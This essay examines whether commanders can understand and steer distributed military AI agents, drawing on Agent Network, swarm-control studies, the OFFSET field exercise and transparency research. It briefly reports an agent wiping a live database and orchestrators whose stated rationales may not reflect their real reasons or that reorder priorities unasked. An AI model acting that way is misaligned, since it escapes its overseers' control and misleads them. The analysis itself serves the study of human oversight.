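# Can a Human Commander Understand and Direct a Distributed AI System?

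## The question and the basic ideas of command

Armed forces are putting growing numbers of software agents, sensors and uncrewed vehicles under the direction of one human commander and a small staff. An agent is a software or robotic unit that senses, decides and acts towards a goal without step-by-step instruction. Agents form a distributed system when many of them share the sensing and deciding, and no single place holds all the reasoning. The question is whether the commander of such a system can still understand what it is doing and why, and still make it do what he or she wants. The answer depends partly on the machines and partly on the much older practice of running an army through subordinates whom the commander cannot watch.

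### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the US Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) launched a project of this kind, Agent Network. In the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and within seconds turn what they find into options for a commander. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, which draws on the same officials, adds that the agents are to recommend courses of action (candidate plans) and speed up work that staff now coordinate by hand across systems and teams. The first uses are military decision-making and "predictive targeting". The project builds on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which already combines intelligence for targeting, and on an orchestrator from the start-up Lumbra, which is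 software that divides a task among agents and combines their results.

The Department of War promises that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. It also promises rigorous testing and oversight throughout development and fielding. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the work, lists the project's scope as campaign planning through "kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The promise is compatible with this scope if a human approves each strike and agents help with everything before it. But then the promise mainly covers one step in the chain, and a commander can lose track of the system at any of the others.

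Within days, an intelligence security official from outside the programme raised doubts. Quoted in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, the official liked the idea of letting people build their own agents but conceded that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge. The official also said that governing them all will be nearly impossible. In May, the Department's AI chief, Stanley (2026), had told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that the Department's general AI platform had already deployed over 60,000 agents, though his examples were looking up the US Code and giving guidance on the law of armed conflict, tasks far removed from targeting.

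Later news has mostly been about growth. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that Maven went from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000 in September, during the war with Iran. In November, Wheatley (2026), in *Lumbra gets $25M in backing to help intelligence community deploy reliable AI*, reported that Lumbra's software traces every claim an agent makes back to the source data, so that an expert can check the claim before anyone acts on it. This is useful for checking the facts in a recommendation, but it doesn't explain why the agents chose one option over another based on those facts. The Department appears to have published no results yet from the testing it promised.

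### Command, control and situation awareness

Soldiers use "command" and "control" for two different activities. Alexander Kott, then chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, and David Alberts, a researcher on military organisation, give working definitions of both in *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?* (2017). Command means setting goals, priorities, rules and constraints, and assigning roles and responsibilities. Control means adjusting what the force does as the situation changes. A general who orders a brigade to hold a river crossing until Friday, and forbids fire near the hospital, is exercising command. Moving a battalion to the north bank on Wednesday, because the enemy has appeared there, is control.

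A commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. Under mission command, the commander gives subordinates that intent and lets them choose how to carry it out. Commanders do this because radio links fail, and because a captain at a bridge usually knows more about the situation there than a general forty kilometres away. Mission command also relies on knowledge that the statement leaves out. A trained captain who reads "hold the crossing" knows that destroying the bridge might stop the enemy but would defeat the purpose if the brigade has to cross next week.

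Companies now apply the same vocabulary to machines. In announcing a $100 million contract from the Department, NODA AI (2026) claims that its orchestrator interprets commander's intent for mixed fleets of uncrewed systems and keeps them acting on it when communications degrade. The company offers no test results. If the claim is true, the software has to supply what the captain supplied from training. Kott and Alberts noted that delegating to the lowest practical level requires trust, and asked how that could work with machines.

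The commander needs situation awareness. The standard account, by the engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels. The first is perception, such as seeing twelve enemy vehicles on the east road. The second is comprehension, such as recognising the vehicles as a bridging unit and concluding that the enemy means to cross. The third is projection, such as expecting the vehicles at the bank by dusk. Each level depends on the one below, so a missed vehicle can spoil a forecast. Agent Network's agents would do much of the perceiving and some of the comprehending before a commander sees anything, so the commander would also need to be aware of the agents' own situation.

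### Who decides, who communicates and who knows

In *Understanding Command and Control* (2006), Alberts and Richard Hayes describe any command arrangement along three dimensions: who has the right to decide, who communicates with whom, and who has which information. Citing later NATO research, Kott and Alberts add that no one arrangement suits every mission, so a force should have several to choose from. Adding agents to a force can change its arrangement without anyone deciding to change it.

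In a conventional headquarters, an intelligence officer judges which developments deserve the commander's attention, and a planning staff decides which few plans to present. If agents scan the feeds and draft the options, they take over much of this judgement. The commander keeps the same formal authority, and the Department technically keeps its promise. But the commander now chooses from options that no person drew up, and never gets to consider those the agents dropped early.

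Maven gives an idea of how much staff work can move to software. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) cites a senior official's figure of 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and a report that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people, achieved output comparable to that of a 2,000-person cell in the Iraq war. Even if that comparison overstates the software's contribution, many of those 2,000 people must have made small decisions about what to pass on and what to doubt, and people or software still make those decisions.

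Communication changes in a similar way. When a logistics officer phones a targeting officer for a figure, the targeting officer also learns that logistics is worried. If both use an agent instead, the logistics officer still gets the figure, but the targeting officer may not learn of the worry. Where units build their own agents, each new agent can add connections that are not on any organisation chart.

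Information can reach senior commanders more directly while also passing between machines unseen. In *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War* (Osborn, 2026), an officer of the 4th Infantry Division says that a new Army command system puts incoming data into one shared layer open to every echelon, so the division's general gets the rawest and most recent data. Previously, a separate command centre had to collect and analyse it first. A general who can see what a platoon sees may well start directing the platoon, which is the opposite of mission command, even if mission command formally remains in place. Meanwhile, in a network of AI agents, intermediate findings can pass from one agent to the next without a human reading them.

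A command can make these arrangements deliberately rather than let them develop by drift. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, says his headquarters watches its agents and decides, daily and weekly, what they may do alone and what a person should check. For now, a human stays in the loop for all of the work. This procedure explicitly allocates decision rights, which most accounts of military agents do not describe. Still, many small weekly permissions could add up to an arrangement that nobody would have approved all at once. Eubank also says little about who talks to whom or who knows what.

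### Swarms, orchestrators and sensor networks

The term "distributed system" covers machines that pose rather different problems for a commander. In a swarm, many robots coordinate largely among themselves and a person directs them as a group. The Department's Swarm Forge project, which Stanley describes as a semi-autonomous swarm development programme, is an example. In the purest swarms, each robot responds only to its neighbours and surroundings, and these local responses produce the movement of the whole. No robot holds the overall plan, so the commander cannot learn from any of them why the swarm as a whole moved as it did.

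Some distributed AI systems have a central agent, called an orchestrator, that directs subordinate agents. Lumbra's software uses this design for intelligence data, and NODA AI's uses it for vehicles. A commander can question the orchestrator, but its answers depend on what the subordinate agents passed up, and reasons can be lost at each hand-off.

A network of sensors and decision aids also includes people. Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, according to Palantir demonstrations cited by Tom's Hardware. Its image-recognition software draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and a recommender proposes a weapon for each target. Analysts and officers link these steps. The reasoning is therefore split between software and several people, each of whom may assume that someone else has done the checking.

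Agent Network builds on both Lumbra and Maven, so it combines an orchestrator with a sensor network. We may learn little about it from an experiment in which one operator steers fifty simulated drones, and studying Agent Network may teach us little about steering drones that way.

### What Kott and Alberts predicted

Kott and Alberts asked how to command an army of "intelligent things" before the language models behind most current agents existed. They went through the functions of command and control one at a time and predicted where machines would do well and badly. They ran no experiments and argued from general knowledge of people and machines.

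| Function | Where machines would do well | Where machines would do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Sticking to stated goals; flagging goals that conflict; having no personal agenda | Working from vague intent; negotiating with people; earning trust; helping to divide up roles |
| Control | Adjusting fast; coping with overload; dropping past decisions | Staying slow enough for people to follow and trust |
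| Gathering data | Handling large volumes evenly; noticing contradictions | Spotting unconventional leads or a clever deception |
| Understanding the situation | Fitting data to existing models | Coping when reality calls for a new model |
| Prediction | Applying formal models exhaustively | Explaining the chain of reasoning; telling a convincing story |
| Decision-making | Searching many solutions without bias | Explaining; finding unusual solutions; handling emotion and politics |
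| Execution | No particular strength | Negotiating; grasping unstated preferences; building mutual reliance |

The machine in this table is fast, rigorous and literal-minded, and it can barely talk to people. The last two points no longer hold for language models. Kott and Alberts expected officers to find it "difficult and infuriating" to state goals as formally as machines would require. Officers can now write them in ordinary prose, and the Department could hardly have deployed 60,000 agents otherwise. But this removes a useful check, because having to state goals precisely forces a commander to notice when two of them conflict. A language model given a vague order can guess at what is missing and carry on, and the commander may never learn that the order was incomplete.

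The prediction about explanation has also proved wrong, at least as they worded it. A language model will write a clear rationale for almost any recommendation, though the rationale may not report what actually produced the recommendation. By 2022, Meta's program Cicero had negotiated in plain English with human players of the board game Diplomacy and finished in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. Language models now produce original mathematics, so it is no longer true in general that machines fail to find unusual solutions. But mathematics has no enemy planting false evidence, so the prediction about deception has to be judged separately.

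Kott returned to the subject of deception a year later in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things* (2018). He argued that question-answering programs worked on large, stable and fairly accurate bodies of text such as encyclopedias, but would not work on battlefield data, which changes quickly and which an enemy distorts. He also thought such tools could not sustain a continuous dialogue with soldiers. Language models can sustain one, but it is harder to establish how well they answer when someone deliberately gives them false information, and Agent Network's launch material contains nothing on this.

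Some of the predicted strengths have also held up poorly. Errors and omissions were supposed to become less likely, yet language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently. Defense One quotes Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argues from computational complexity theory that this is unavoidable because a model performs a limited number of operations for each word-fragment it produces, and some tasks must require more. The argument is sound, but any reasoner that can do only a fixed amount of computation has such limits, including a human staff, and an agent can hand a hard calculation to an ordinary program. It doesn't settle how often agents will err on headquarters work. In the same article, Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, describes a company whose agent wiped a live database and warns about confident agents that nobody is watching.

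One forecast from 2017 was that people would struggle to follow and trust machines during rapid adjustment because the machines would be so fast. That forecast looks stronger now that responding "within seconds" is a selling point.

### Understanding and directing

Kott also expected that autonomous machines would often behave in ways that soldiers found inexplicable, and that direct human control would become impossible or would shrink to deciding whether to take a specific destructive action. That is close to the arrangement Agent Network's promise describes, with agents preparing and a commander approving. His forecast contains two separate difficulties. One is whether the commander understands the system: can he or she tell what the agents are doing, why, and what they are likely to do next? The other is whether the commander can direct it, so that when a goal, a priority or a limit changes,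 the agents' behaviour changes to match, and in time. (Whether human control or human command is the right ideal is a further dispute, about what a commander should answer for.)

A commander can direct a system without understanding it, or understand it without being able to direct it. Someone who sends a swarm of robots to search a valley may get a thorough search without knowing why the robots took the routes they did. Kott's design for a defensive cyber agent, which lives on a vehicle's computer and hunts for enemy malware, shows the reverse case. The design lets a human controller observe, direct and modify what the agent does, but Kott accepts that jamming will often cut the controller off, and that the agent may break the computer it is defending. A controller who knows the agent's rules well may foresee that it is about to delete a file the vehicle needs, but have no way to stop it.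 The two problems need different remedies, such as better explanations for the swarm's commander and a more reliable radio link for the agent's controller.

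## Directing many machines at once

An order to a distributed system goes through several translations before any machine moves, and each one can change it. Suppose a company has to enter a village at noon. The commander's intent is to learn beforehand who is there, without putting residents at risk. A staff officer or a program turns that intent into goals and limits, such as looking at every building by 11:30 and keeping away from the school. Each goal needs a tactic, a ready-made behaviour such as circling a building and photographing its walls. Each tactic needs particular vehicles to carry it out. Finally, each vehicle has to find a route, avoid power lines and return when its battery runs low.

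*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes software that handles the later steps for a mixed fleet of small drones and ground robots. The commander picks a tactic named Surveil and points at a building. A program called the dispatcher assigns nearby drones that carry the right cameras, and each drone then plans its own path.

The first translation tends to drop the purpose. If the company runs late and will not arrive until three, an officer who knows why the survey mattered will send the drones out again at half past two, but a system that holds only the goal "every building by 11:30" will not, because it has already met that goal. The choice of tactic can miss the goal itself, because a menu holds only what its designers thought of, and photographs of outside walls show little of who is indoors. The dispatcher allocates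 drones by camera and distance, and its rules ignore the commander's wish to save the nearest drone for later. One commander who used the system also complained that the route planner might discard waypoints that were too close together, or take a robot around the outside of the whole site.

These failures can look alike to the commander. If there are no photographs of the north wall, the cause may be a badly worded goal, an unsuitable tactic, a poor choice of drone or an odd route. Repeating the order helps with only some of these problems.

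### Why nobody can steer every machine

Commanders accept these translations because they can't do without them. The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby gave the general reason in the 1950s in his law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of different states a thing can be in. Suppose a system faces D different disturbances, its controller has R different responses, and under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The controller then cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. With twelve disturbances and three responses, at least four outcomes remain possible. To hold the system to a single outcome, the controller needs as many responses as there are disturbances.

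Engineers usually count variety in bits, where n bits distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. If each of 100 machines is waiting, travelling, searching or returning, together they have 4¹⁰⁰ = 2²⁰⁰ configurations, so an order that fixes the state of every machine must carry 200 bits. A choice among 64 tactics carries six bits, and naming one of 32 buildings adds five. A commander who chose one of the 64 tactics every ten seconds would need 34 choices, or nearly six minutes, to convey 200 bits, and by then the machines would have changed state. Real machines also differ in position, speed and battery level, so 200 bits is a very low estimate.

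With local autonomy, each machine picks its own state from what it senses, and the commander's six bits only have to select the rules they all use to do so. Much of the detail doesn't matter to the commander. If ten similar drones have to photograph ten walls, there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign one wall to each drone, or about 22 bits of choice, and any of these assignments will do.

This works as long as the tactics and local rules together cover every distinction that matters. If they omit one, the commander has to go back to naming machines individually, and the shortage of variety returns.

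### Ways of steering a group

The simplest way to direct a group is to call tactics as a football coach calls plays. In the system that Adams and colleagues describe, the commander could assign a tactic to vehicles by call sign, assign it to a labelled group, or let the dispatcher choose the vehicles. The team also wrote mission plans in advance as trees of tactics, and the commander started each phase by pressing a virtual button. One press could launch dozens of vehicles. But the interface gave the commander no real way to amend the plan once the mission had started, so the commander had to respond to anything unexpected by calling a new tactic.

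Another approach works through a few members of the swarm. Brown, Goodrich and colleagues, in *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction*, simulated agents that move at constant speed and steer by their neighbours: away from any that come too close, into line with those nearby, and towards all that they can see. They approximate the aligning rule as

dθᵢ/dt = k/(nᵢ + 1) × Σⱼ (θⱼ − θᵢ)

where θᵢ is an agent's heading, nᵢ is its number of neighbours, the sum runs over those neighbours, and k sets how briskly it turns. An agent heading due north (0°) with neighbours at 10° and 20° turns towards 10°, the average of the three. If every agent does this, and chains of neighbours link the whole group, the headings converge and the agents form a flock.

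The same agents can also settle into a ring that circles a fixed point. Flock and ring are both attractors, patterns that the group returns to after a small disturbance. The first of Brown and colleagues' two proposed "invariants" is that people perceive and manage a swarm through such collective patterns. A person can choose between flock and ring with a single bit, and the agents' own dynamics determine how each agent moves. Because the pattern is stable, the person can also look away for a while without the group losing the pattern.

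The person steers by setting a waypoint that only some members, the leaders, receive. The leaders combine the pull of the waypoint with the influence of their neighbours, and the other members follow. In one set of simulations, the researchers varied the number of leaders from 10 to 100 and the weight they gave to the waypoint from 0.1 to 1. A simulated human sent a constant command for 200 seconds, and the group then had 50 seconds to settle. Drawing the leaders towards a point turned a flock into a ring if there were enough leaders and they gave the waypoint enough weight. Turning a ring into a flock this way was less reliable. The leaders pulled ahead, the flock stretched out, and it usually curled back into a ring after the command stopped. Changing the leaders' headings instead produced a flock that lasted. Brown and colleagues concede that simulated robots under a simulated human are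 fairly weak evidence, but they also cite experiments in which people steered flocks and reshaped rings.

The second invariant is a trade-off between span, the number of agents a person influences, and persistence, how long the person influences them. When eight volunteers steered flocks of 100, the flocks turned at 4.9 degrees a second with 70 leaders and at 3.0 with 40. With very few leaders, the person may never manage the change. The same trade-off applies to observation. Someone can tell a flock from a ring by watching 20% of the agents for two time steps, or 2% of them for twenty. An enemy who jams the links to most of a swarm can therefore make it slow to redirect and interpret, even if the remaining links work perfectly.

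The simulations used flat geometry and very simple agents. It is unclear what would correspond to a flock in a team of language-model agents that draft plans, and a commander who nudges such a team has no guarantee that it will settle back into a known pattern.

### When waiting works better

When ordered to form a ring, some of the simulated leaders began to circle in opposite directions, and the ring formed properly only after the orders stopped. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) had introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for situations like this, in which an operator does better to let a swarm stabilise before giving another command. In the paper's experiment, people directed a swarm to search for targets under communication delays. The delays hurt performance, but a display that predicted the swarm's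 motion removed this effect. Operators exploited neglect benevolence in two ways, which worked equally well.

Waiting to send an order can save time. Suppose a drone's speed in metres per minute always equals its remaining distance in metres, and it can stop dead. It sets off for a point 200 metres away, and the commander immediately decides that it should stop at 100 metres instead. If the commander sends the new order at once, the drone slows as it approaches the 100-metre mark and takes 4.6 minutes to come within a metre of it. If the commander waits 42 seconds, the drone reaches the mark while still moving fast under the old order, and the new order stops it there. But if the commander waits two minutes, the drone has travelled 173 metres and must come back, so it takes 6.3 minutes in total to come within a metre of the mark.

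In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved that the effect exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for finding the best moment to intervene. They expected people to be poor at estimating that moment unaided. A later experiment, *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, found that people could learn to approximate the best timing and that suitable displays helped them.

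All of this concerns how long a swarm takes to reach its new goal. But armies often change an order for other reasons, such as civilians walking into the area. The machines' behavior in the next few seconds then matters more than how soon they reach the new pattern, and a commander who has learned to wait could wait at the wrong time. A system that benefits from neglect therefore also needs a stop command that takes effect immediately.

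### How many machines one person can handle

The usual estimate of how many robots one person can handle is "fan-out". Olsen and Wood defined it in *Fan-out* using the time a robot stays active and the time its operator spends on it. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) use a closely related version in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. Neglect time (NT) is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to bring its performance back up.

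Suppose a robot can go 60 seconds without attention and then needs 10. While it works alone, the operator has time to serve 60/10 = 6 other robots, and gets back to the first just as its performance is about to drop too far. That makes seven robots in all. In general,

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

where the added one is the robot that the operator has just left. The derivation assumes identical robots that do not depend on one another, so Crandall and colleagues treat the figure as an upper bound. It also depends on the standard the operator accepts. Someone who tolerates sloppier work can leave each robot for longer and, by the formula, manage more of them.

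The formula leaves out the time a robot waits for useful instructions while the returning operator works out what it has been doing. If this takes five seconds, each visit lasts 15 seconds instead of 10, and fan-out falls to 60/(10 + 5) + 1 = 5. If it takes 20 seconds, fan-out falls to 3. Brown and colleagues add this delay to the formula as "observation time" and count flocks rather than individual robots, so a fan-out of three means three flocks.

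In a test of the prediction, 33 people each had to keep four flocks of 100 simulated agents on course, with only one flock visible at a time. The target headings drifted. A flock counted as under control if it stayed within five degrees of its target heading for at least half the session.

| Time to observe and steer a flock | Time a flock could go unattended | Predicted fan-out (rounded down) | Measured fan-out |
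|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 s | 19.3 s | 4 | 2.93 |
| 5.5 s | 5.7 s | 2 | 1.72 |
| 18.5 s | 19.3 s | 2 | 1.48 |
| 18.5 s | 5.7 s | 1 | 0.51 |

The formula ranks the conditions correctly but overestimates performance in all of them. In the hardest condition, people kept fewer than one flock on course on average. But in the easiest, a person steered nearly 300 agents, too many for anyone to steer individually.

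By the same arithmetic, if each of 100 drones could operate unattended for 15 minutes, their commander would have 900/99 seconds, or about nine, to serve each one. In practice, the commander has to give most orders to groups.

### The OFFSET field study

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, tested this in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET). Adams and colleagues describe the vehicles and software of one of its two main teams, led by Raytheon BBN. They collected their data at the last of six field exercises, in November 2021, at an urban training site at Fort Campbell. The swarm had to search the buildings for intelligence, find a high-value target and secure it. Machine-readable tags represented enemies, explosives and civilians. A hostile tag could "neutralise" a vehicle, which then had to reach a medic or return to the launch area before rejoining the mission.

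Two commanders took turns. Both had developed the system, had worked on the project since 2017, and spent three to eight hours a week using the interface. During a shift, the commander stood in an upstairs room, out of sight of the swarm, wearing a virtual-reality headset that displayed a three-dimensional model of the site, like a sand table. The commander could turn, enlarge and move through the model. Vehicles with the same tactic appeared as a group in the same shade, and pointing at a vehicle showed its payload, battery and current task. The commander used hand controllers to call tactics and start the phases of the mission plan.

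To measure workload, the researchers fitted each commander with a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. A meter recorded noise in the room. Neural networks used the readings to estimate cognitive, physical, auditory and speech workload. The headset had no room for an eye tracker, so for visual workload the researchers used an average from an earlier model of a person supervising one remotely piloted aircraft. They combined the components every five seconds into a score from 0 to 100 and counted 60 or more as overload. They also asked the commander to rate their workload about every ten minutes.

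Over twelve shifts, this gave 12,181 usable estimates. Adams and colleagues report that 3.2% of them were in the overload range, but their count of 377 works out to 3.1%. No estimates fell in the underload range. The researchers answer the question in their paper's title with an unqualified yes.

The overload was clustered, with more than half of it in two shifts under the same commander. On 16 November, important visitors were watching, and the plan was to launch all 91 real vehicles at once. Launches on this scale usually leave many vehicles blocked by others, and the commander normally gives them time to clear the blockages themselves. With visitors present, this commander stepped in early with extra orders. In the first 35 minutes, 16.2% of the estimates were in overload, compared with 4.7% in the rest of the shift. The study cannot show that waiting would have worked better, but the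 episode is consistent with research on neglect benevolence.

The next day the wind was high and the mobile network kept failing. The longest overload of the exercise, four minutes and fifteen seconds, came while the commander was trying to get orders through a faulty system. The swarm had just been cut to 30 simulated vehicles, so its size can't have been the cause.

Both commanders said afterwards that selecting individual vehicles was a burden. On some shifts the swarm mixed real and simulated drones, and the automatic dispatcher assigned tasks without distinguishing between them. When people were standing near the real drones and only simulated ones were safe to launch, a commander had to pick those out by hand, one at a time. One commander said the two of them were then "stuck in the mud" and had no attention left for anything higher-level. The same commander recalled giving orders even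 though position data arrived at least half a minute late: "We were flying blind." Both also found it disruptive to leave the virtual world to answer colleagues' questions.

This evidence for a plain yes has limits. Both commanders were expert developers, so the result is weak evidence of how an officer with a month's training would do. The workload figure could be too high or too low, because the visual part was a stand-in and stress seems to have inflated the physical part. The number 100 is also generous, since on 16 November the commander deployed 74 different real vehicles while the visitors watched, and reached 103 only after the team had added 30 simulated ones. Larger real fleets were ready on two other days, but the network failed on one, and the two commanders shared the work on the other, which was the final shift. They disagreed about whether sharing made the job easier or harder.

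The commander also had a lot of help. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety and ran the dispatcher. A team member often chose the next plan or tactic, and the commander then carried out that decision. Finally, the tags were easy to recognise, and Adams and colleagues expect that errors in recognising real objects might raise the workload.

Within these limits, the study shows that one expert can keep a large mixed swarm working for hours if the communications work and the software can be trusted to allocate vehicles. It did not measure how well the commanders understood the swarm, though one episode suggests there were gaps. During the longest overload of 16 November, the commander spent three minutes and 35 seconds trying to establish how many vehicles were still active.

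### When the swarm changes size

The size of a swarm is rarely constant, since vehicles break down, run out of power or join from elsewhere. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) examines how such changes affect the person watching, using two studies with 34 people recruited online. Each participant watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours crossing a map. Partway through a clip one drone vanished, and at the end the participant had to name its colour and rate the mental workload from 1 to 7.

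In the first study, clips showed 4 to 20 drones, and the number of drones stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. After an increase, people rated the workload the same as or lower than when the number had not changed. After a decrease, they rated it the same or higher, as if they still felt some of the effort of the larger swarm. Accuracy hardly changed. The second study used 8 to 24 drones and changes of four or more. The pattern in the ratings largely remained with changes of four and disappeared with changes of eight, but accuracy now fell after increases and improved after decreases.

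Hunt and colleagues conclude that a large jump shocks people and so resets their sense of workload. This conclusion is less secure than the others because they had predicted that larger jumps would push workload further from the baseline, but the ratings moved closer to it. The reset may be real, and several participants did describe large increases as startling, but it needs a separate test.

Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones a few at a time and using larger changes to clear the lingering load. A commander can follow the first part when reinforcements arrive, but the enemy decides how many drones are lost at once. The experiment also tested only watching. They point out that software can do most of that, and that an operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. In OFFSET, too, the commanders complained mainly about assigning tasks.

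### Orders in ordinary language

In OFFSET, a person still turned the intent into tactics. Language-model orchestrators can now do this too. As recently as 2024, US Army researchers regarded the problem as largely unsolved. In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) noted that research on multi-level learning systems had typically gone no further than two levels, and that people could give feedback at only one of them.

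Scout AI, a US start-up, has since demonstrated a system with more levels than that. Jacobs reports in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* that someone typed a command into the company's Fury Orchestrator at a test site in California. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) planned the mission and passed parts of it to models about a tenth that size on a ground vehicle and drones. Those models sent commands to the software that drives and flies the machines. With nobody intervening after the initial command, the vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, one of which blew up an unarmed truck.

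The demonstration shows that the system can now carry out a typed order through to a strike. One success against an undefended truck cannot show how often the system would misread an order, or what it would do if the truck were parked beside a bus. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whom Jacobs quotes in support of military AI, warns that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably. The company expects the system to need at least another year of development before deployment.

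A commander who types orders can express far more than one who chooses from a fixed menu of 64 tactics. But a commander who finds no suitable tactic on the menu knows that the system cannot do what he or she has in mind, whereas an orchestrator given the same request as a typed order will usually produce a plan anyway, based on a guess.

The difficulty grows when the system can also change its priorities. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical system that coordinates several levels of command and reorders priorities without being asked. It may be responding to new intelligence, which is the kind of initiative that mission command is meant to encourage, or it may have misunderstood the commander's intent. The commander can see the same result in both cases.

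Suppose a commander orders the system to protect a river crossing, and it moves half its reconnaissance drones from the north bank to the east road. It may have received a report of enemy vehicles on that road, or it may have taken "crossing" to mean the road junction east of the river. The drones' movement looks the same to the commander in either case. Units further down then receive new tasks based on the new priority. They can carry out those tasks perfectly even if the priority is wrong, so their performance won't reveal the mistake.

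Generals have always had this problem with captains, but a general can telephone a captain and usually knows whether that captain tends to be rash. An orchestrator will also answer if the commander asks, but its stated reason may not be the true one. A more direct check would be to run the same order again without the new report. If the drones still went to the east road, that would suggest that the report was not the reason. However, Richard and colleagues point out that such systems can produce different plans from identical inputs. One rerun therefore proves little, and a commander in the middle of a battle has no time for many.

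The commander could instead require the system to get approval for certain changes of priority, but someone has to decide in advance which ones. Richard and colleagues describe two proposals that a simple test would put in the same class. One moves a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The other removes the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Requiring approval for every reassignment would swamp the commander with requests, and a narrower rule would protect the screening unit only if the rule's author had foreseen the danger.

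## What one machine should show about its reasoning

A commander who watches half the drones leave for the east road can see what the system is doing but not why. Designers of military displays have mostly studied a simpler problem, in which one machine recommends one plan and a person decides whether to follow it. They use "transparency" to mean how well an interface lets a person understand a machine's intent, reasoning and expected results. The framework they use most often is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed for the US Army in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). It describes what a machine would have to display about itself to support each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection).

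### The three levels of the SAT model

Suppose an uncrewed reconnaissance vehicle has to reach a hill overlooking a ford by 05:30, and its software recommends a track through the woods instead of the main road.

Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goal and what it proposes to do. The commander would see a map with the vehicle's position, its fuel at 70%, the hill marked as the destination, and a dashed line through the woods. In one prototype that Chen and colleagues describe, the dashed line turns solid when the operator approves the route. The map is enough for the commander to notice if the agent misread the order and chose the wrong hill.

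Level 2 adds the reasons and the constraints behind them. The road is four kilometres shorter, but it passes a village where a patrol reported enemy vehicles, and the woods offer cover. The vehicle must also stay in radio contact, and it has no data on signal strength in one valley along the track. The Army's display for a robot that accompanies an infantry squad marks such points on the map with icons: a blue one with a phone mast where the robot needs signal data, a hazard icon where rough ground might overheat it, and a green eye where it has a clear view. A commander who knows that another unit cleared the village at midnight can see that the main reason for choosing the woods no longer holds.

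Level 3 is the forecast and its uncertainty. The vehicle should arrive at 05:20 with 40% of its fuel left, but fog could delay it until 05:50, and the weather report is three hours old. If a company is due at the ford at 05:40, the possible delay may be reason enough to reject the route.

Uncertainty is hard to show well. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks small, but it improves the odds about fivefold, from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest ranges and graphics, such as a projected path with a wider margin where the vehicle is less certain to stay on it. They also advise showing the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people take bigger risks when they are trying to avoid a loss. But an 85% chance of arriving on time is the same forecast as a 15% chance of arriving late, so the designer's choice of wording has some influence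 on how much risk the commander takes.

Chen and colleagues think the levels of display, unlike Endsley's levels of awareness, do not build on one another. They suggest that someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome. In the example, showing only those two would hide the outdated report about the village. Nobody had tested the suggestion when Bhaskara reviewed the research for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (2017).

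### An agent that was wrong three times in eight

A good display should produce calibrated reliance, meaning that people accept a machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. As Chen and colleagues point out, the display should therefore reduce trust in a machine that often errs. The better experiments count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately, because counting how often people follow the machine doesn't show whether they were right to do so.

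Mercado and colleagues (2016) report the best-known experiment of this kind in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. College students directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent offered a preferred plan and an alternative, and the student picked one. Each student completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display for each block. The simplest display showed only the plans. Another added the agent's reasons, as text and as a chart whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest display also showed uncertainty, for example through a note that fog might affect the vehicles' speed and a see-through vehicle icon.

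In three of the eight missions, the agent's preferred plan was wrong because its calculations left out information such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. The students received this information in messages, mixed with irrelevant ones. The table uses the rates in Bhaskara's review. The overall figures are averages of those rates, weighted for five right plans and three wrong ones.

| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Right choices overall |
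|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

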